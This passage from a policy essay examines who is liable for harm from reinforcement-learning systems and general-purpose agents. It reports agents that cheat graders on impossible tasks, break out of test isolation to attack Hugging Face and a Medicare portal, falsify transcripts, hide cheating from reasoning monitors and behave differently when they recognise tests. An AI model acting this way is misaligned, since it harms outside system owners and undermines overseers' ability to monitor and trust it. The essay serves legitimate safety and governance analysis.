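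Although the jury placed most of the blame on the nearest human, Tesla faced most of the damages. The verdict is also the closest real parallel to the warehouse robots in the loading bay. It suggests that a developer can't always rely on a manual that tells people where to use a product if it could have prevented the product from working elsewhere. However, this is one jury's decision under Florida law, and other courts need not follow it.

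Neither crash can test the hardest version of Matthias's argument, because neither involved a controller that learned something dangerous after release despite precautions that experts considered adequate at the time.

### What contracts can shift

Developers and deployers can agree between themselves who will pay for an accident, but the new directive forbids contracts that exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

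Suppose the developer and the warehouse firm are both liable to the lorry driver for €300,000. He can collect the full amount from either, and chooses the firm because it is nearby. A court then decides that the developer was 70 percent responsible, which would normally entitle the firm to recover €210,000 from the developer. But the purchase contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or €40,000, so the firm ends up paying the other €260,000.

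In a 2025 article for Stanford Law School, Olga Mack cited data from the contract-data company TermScout showing that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38 percent capped their customers'. These figures cover AI contracts in general, not just those for reinforcement learning systems. A cap can be reasonable, because a single accident, such as a flood, could bankrupt a small developer without one, and a customer may prefer a lower price to a promise the developer couldn't afford to keep. But a cap also weakens the developer's reason to prevent accidents, and the deployer may not know enough to prevent them itself.

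For a high-risk system under the AI Act, the deployer has a right to instructions for use. The instructions must describe the system's expected accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and any changes the developer has planned. The act doesn't require them to include the reward function, the training logs or the rejected versions. Its rule on written agreements obliges suppliers to give a provider the information and technical access it needs, and breaking that rule can now bring a fine. The rule gives an ordinary deployer no similar right.

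Some deployers don't ask for enough either. A practitioner writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes repeated gaps in companies' evidence of how they use, monitor and log their systems. These gaps arise partly from the misconception that compliance is the vendor's job. A utility that believes this might discover only after a flood that nobody on its staff had the authority to switch off the pump controller.

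A better contract could require the developer to disclose the reward function, announce each retraining, keep old versions and let the deployer test a new version before it goes live. One town may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, but 30 towns buying together might get them. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms, though these are for contracts between providers and their suppliers.

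Such terms are important because the AI Act entitles the utility to the developer's test results and known failure modes only after it has made a substantial modification and become the provider. The utility needs that information earlier, to judge whether lowering the spill penalty from €100 to €80 would be a substantial modification. Before the change, when it could still decide to keep the penalty at €100, it has to rely on the instructions and whatever its contract provides.

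## Who is responsible when the trained system is a general-purpose agent?

The pump controller's instructions at least state which tank it runs and how high the water may rise. Suppose the utility also buys an AI agent to order spare parts and answer customers. The agent is a language model that can browse the web, run programs and operate other software, so no instructions can list everything that staff may ask it to do. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, and in 2026 several broke into real computer systems during training or tests, before anyone had sold them.

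### How an agent learns from a score

In a language-model agent, the policy is the model. It observes the text so far, which includes the task, its own earlier reasoning and its tools' output. Each action adds a fragment of text, and some of this text is commands to tools. At the end of an attempt, an automated grader gives a score, for example 1 if a repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

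In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each score with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $n$ is the number of attempts. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model tries eight times to repair a program. One attempt repairs it, one copies the answer from a file the model wasn't supposed to open, and six fail. The repair and the copied answer each score 1, and the failures score 0. Subtracting the average of 0.25 gives both the repair and the copied answer +0.75. If the program can't be repaired, only the copied answer scores 1, so it gets +0.875 and the seven honest attempts get −0.125 each. Training on an impossible task with a grader that can be fooled therefore reinforces only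 cheating.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something similar in real training. During a run that contributed to an internal research model, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code and probed the limits of its tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what the model did later. OpenAI also traces unauthorised messages between agents to training in which it taught agents to work together.

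OpenAI now wants graders to reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Somebody has to set the size of that reward. If stopping always earns 0.3 and a solution earns 1, the agent does best by giving up on every task it has less than a 30 percent chance of solving, including many that are hard but not broken. Rewarding only correct reports avoids this, but the developer has to know which tasks are broken.

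### Why the parties' roles shift

The authority responsible for the pump could set a limit on floods because everyone knew what the controller was for. A general-purpose agent has no comparable operating domain, so its developer writes most of the safety requirements in general terms, such as that the agent must stay within its task and permissions. Whether an agent has overstepped may depend on what a particular customer meant by a request.

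Training also carries risks. A pump policy training in a simulator can't flood a real street, but an agent often trains with real software tools, sometimes with internet access. If its isolation fails, it can harm outsiders before the developer has decided whether to release it.

Deployers decide what a released agent can reach. The utility might let it read invoices, send emails, pay suppliers or change the pump's settings. Each permission creates hazards that the developer couldn't have tested at that utility. The surrounding software, often called a harness, passes commands to the tools and can block them. After the July attack described below, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure. OpenAI found that their tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service.

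That figure comes from OpenAI's own test and doesn't apply to harnesses that customers build. But it suggests that a deployer that connects the bare model to its own software takes over a large share of the safety work, perhaps without knowing it.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents that should have worked separately got onto the internet, shared what they found, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

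In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The agents could already produce the answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

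Impossible tasks played a large part. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, and its two accounts give the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
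- On 27 June, a security alarm led responders to a test run in which agents were communicating this way. The on-call staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the run.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, and cyber tests resumed two days later.

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI learned of its own role only on 20 July. The programmer Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already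 done so while responding to the attack.

OpenAI developed, deployed and tested the agents, so it had no customer to share the blame with. It owed Hugging Face an isolated test environment, staff who would stop a run when isolation failed, and a prompt warning. Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't fit this case well, because by 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a cyber test were communicating in ways they shouldn't, even if nobody there predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

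OpenAI might reply that no single person had the whole picture. The leaders who handled the July alarm didn't know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. That makes it harder to blame an individual, but it is a reason to hold the company responsible. For much the same reason, the UN rules on automated driving require auditors to examine how a manufacturer finds and handles risks.

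### When a contractor runs the test

Developers also hire outside firms to test their agents, which divides responsibility again. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test run by Irregular, a security company. The test was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but Irregular had misconfigured it. The test's fictional target also happened to share its name with a real web domain, so the model attacked a real website. Meta likewise blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for breaches during tests of Meta's models.

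Calling the cause a misconfiguration doesn't settle who is responsible for the damage. The contractor controlled the test environment and should have checked that it was isolated from the internet. The developer chose the contractor, supplied a model capable of breaking into websites, and could have asked for proof of isolation first. It would have taken little effort to try loading an outside web page from inside the environment, and to give the fictional target a domain ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that it can never belong to a real site.

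The website's owner had no contract with either company and couldn't guard against a test it didn't know about. From the owner's point of view, it makes sense to hold both companies responsible and let them divide the liability between themselves, as with the injured lorry driver. Shared rules would make it easier to tell which company was careless. After Anthropic's own incidents, a company spokesperson said the field needs stronger common standards for building and securing test environments, according to a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

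### Eighty-three days to an email

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. When a government portal for Medicare statistics denied it access to some information, the agent broke in. It retrieved public and non-public data but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later.

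| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Monitoring the agent while it worked |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | An agreed government contact for AI incidents |

A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the weeks before discovery, when the company had not yet noticed anything to report. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

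OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he called its response "not good enough" and said it had learned that informing people early is better, even with partial information. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over US\$500,000 a day reviewing old records for more incidents. Monitoring the agents at the time might have made some of that review unnecessary.

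Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The portal was an old system, and Services Australia owes the public competent security. But weak security doesn't give anyone permission to enter a system, and OpenAI was better placed to stop its own agent than website owners everywhere were to prepare for it.

The legal consequences look slight. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computer-crime laws usually require a person who meant to gain access or knew it was unauthorised. The government's review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the offence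 would apply when a model does harm that its company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need to show that the model had intent, a concept Ashton found hard to define, but courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable.

Some incidents reach the public only because outsiders find them. In September, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company said the industry had no clear standard for disclosing it.

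### Who decides whether training may continue?

The developer is mostly responsible for specifying and auditing the safety of a general-purpose agent. The leading companies have written policies that name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and describe what happens when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies include conditions for halting development if the company's protections are inadequate. The company usually makes the final decision itself. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, an overview of the 2025 policies, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, while Google relies on internal councils.

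There is a reasonable case for letting companies set these thresholds. They see new behaviour first and can change a rule in days, while a law may take years. They can also go further than the law requires, as OpenAI (2026) says it does through some practices in its Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of its approach. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost.

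But in the same incident, on-call staff at a company that wanted the test results decided on 27 June not to stop the test. Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it came only afterwards. For alarms in the most severe category, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is much better, but the company can weaken it at any time, and outsiders can't tell whether staff follow it.

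The division of responsibility suggested earlier for the pump would also work here. Developers can set the technical triggers, since officials would struggle to keep them up to date. Public authorities should decide what the company owes outsiders, such as isolation, monitoring and prompt notice, because outsiders bear the harm and have no say in the company's policy.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a safety case should be made before frontier training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context, but during training there is no finished system to assess, since every update changes the policy. A safety case for training would instead have to show that no version can do serious harm before someone stops it. It would therefore depend on the system's isolation, the monitors and the people who respond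 to alarms.

The developer can't calculate the chance of an undetected escape by multiplying the chance that isolation fails by the chance that the monitor misses an escape, because the two failures may be linked, as in the example of the pump and the frost. An agent that can escape may also be able to tamper with the records the monitor reads. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of them, though only on a small scale.

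### What the grader may see

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI relies heavily on automated monitors that read that reasoning. It now requires these monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that letting the grader read a model's reasoning and subtract points for any plan to cheat could backfire. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating. The researchers recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning during training.

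A developer therefore has to decide which information affects the reward and which it reserves for monitoring. If a grader scores how an agent completed a task, it can examine the commands the agent ran and the files it opened. Penalising cheating found there may still teach the agent to cheat less visibly, but it leaves the written reasoning more useful as independent evidence. An auditor deciding how far to trust a monitor should ask what the graders saw in every training run, including runs for earlier versions. What the graders saw is part of the reward's specification, but a formula for the reward might not include it.

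### Which outside checks have legal force?

Several governments have or are planning rules for developers of the most capable models. The rules differ mainly in whether outsiders can inspect the company or only read its reports.

| Check | Legal force | Who examines | What they can see | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding, with fines | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Documents and the model, including source code if needed | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
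| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding, with fines | State officials | The company's published framework, its incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding, with fines | A state office | The company's published framework and incident reports, due within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Australia's planned rules | Proposed, with "significant penalties" | The national AI Safety Institute, with a new regulator enforcing the rules | Enough for an independent evaluation, with details undecided | No date |
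| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor and a board committee | Whatever the company agrees to | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Company pledge | Outsiders working inside the company | Whatever the company agrees to | Pledged in September 2026 |

The EU's powers are the strongest on paper. If documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, and it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's duties generally begin when a developer places a model on the market. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how the company complies with the EU and California rules, covers released models but covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the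 risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

California's act addresses internal use, but its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Most categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts in July might qualify, but the Medicare break-in probably wouldn't, since nobody was hurt and the portal held statistics.

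Two California bills from 2025 were meant to create a market for outside checks. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report them for misconduct.

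Australia's plan responds to the Medicare case. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six proposed duties, including security controls during both development and deployment, independent evaluation, and rapid reporting of incidents. The government hasn't said which models the duties would cover. Its review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

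Voluntary checks can start sooner. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. The pledges could give evaluators a view of training that no state law in the table provides, but their value depends on terms that the companies control.

### What six days inside OpenAI allowed

The METR and Redwood Research investigation of the July attack shows how much those terms matter. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the two first planned. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which no outsider could have obtained by querying a model. They took no payment but accepted roughly \$400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

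OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents did in July, but not whether OpenAI should have acted in May. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say they note any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

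They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. An agency with a legal right to investigate wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. After the Tempe crash, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board could examine Uber's staffing and supervision as well as the car's software.

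METR has since called for broader investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that these investigations could take weeks or months. They would also require access to the training records that the July investigation left out.

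Legal powers won't help much without people who can use them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate serious incidents would come from. The European Commission faces the same problem, as does any company that keeps its promise to embed evaluators.

### What can a deployer check for itself?

The water utility can't inspect the agent's training, but it can check what the agent can do on the utility's systems. Suppose it gives the agent 12 tools. It can list them, confirm that none changes the pump's settings, and require a person to approve every payment. Like a shield on a controller, these limits work without anyone understanding the model. They hold only if the other software is secure, because an agent may find a way to do something that none of its tools was meant to allow.

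The utility can also test the agent on the utility's own tasks, using copies of its systems and fake payments. If the agent completes 600 typical tasks without overstepping its permissions, the $3/n$ calculation gives an upper limit of 0.5 percent on the rate of breaches per task. At 200 tasks a day, that still allows one breach a day on average. The result stops applying when the developer replaces the model or the utility adds a tool.

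Logs of real use are more informative, as long as the agent can't edit them. The utility should keep them on a separate system that records every command, and somebody should have the authority to suspend the agent without waiting for the developer. If the utility notices that the agent has been visiting websites unrelated to its tasks, it can cut off access that day. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI could have done that.

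The developer still has to answer the questions that a deployer can't settle by testing. These are whether training rewarded cheating, whether the developer's monitors cover the deployer's account, and whether the model behaved badly in tests that the developer never published. Few deployers are large enough to demand this information, which is a practical argument for requiring developers to disclose it to everyone.

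### When the agent recognises a test

A pump policy behaves the same in a test as in use if its readings are the same, but a language model can detect clues that a situation is artificial and act differently.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When Anthropic audited its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model that year, the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in about 13 percent of the transcripts. That is a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

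Recognition weakens an audit in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and does so in a share $q$ of them. Only the other tests are informative, so after $n$ clean tests the upper limit on its failure rate in real use becomes:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1 percent if the model recognises none of them, 0.115 percent if it recognises 13 percent, and 1 percent if it recognises 90 percent. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no evidence about real use. An auditor who doesn't know $q$ can't calculate the limit.

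In September 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo reported that training a model called o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule, reduced its rate of covert actions in their tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that awareness of being tested itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

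The July attack shows that agents can also behave worse when they recognise a test. The agents' reasoning referred constantly to the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. A customer's agent with no scorer to satisfy might never have done this, so the test could overstate the risk in ordinary use, even though the test itself damaged Hugging Face.

Auditors can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks, with real file names and the harness that customers use, and by comparing test results with logs from actual use. If an agent oversteps its permissions in one test out of 1,000 but in one real task out of 100, the tests underestimate how often it does so. The comparison requires records that belong to the deployers and may contain their customers' emails, so the developer can't simply hand them over.
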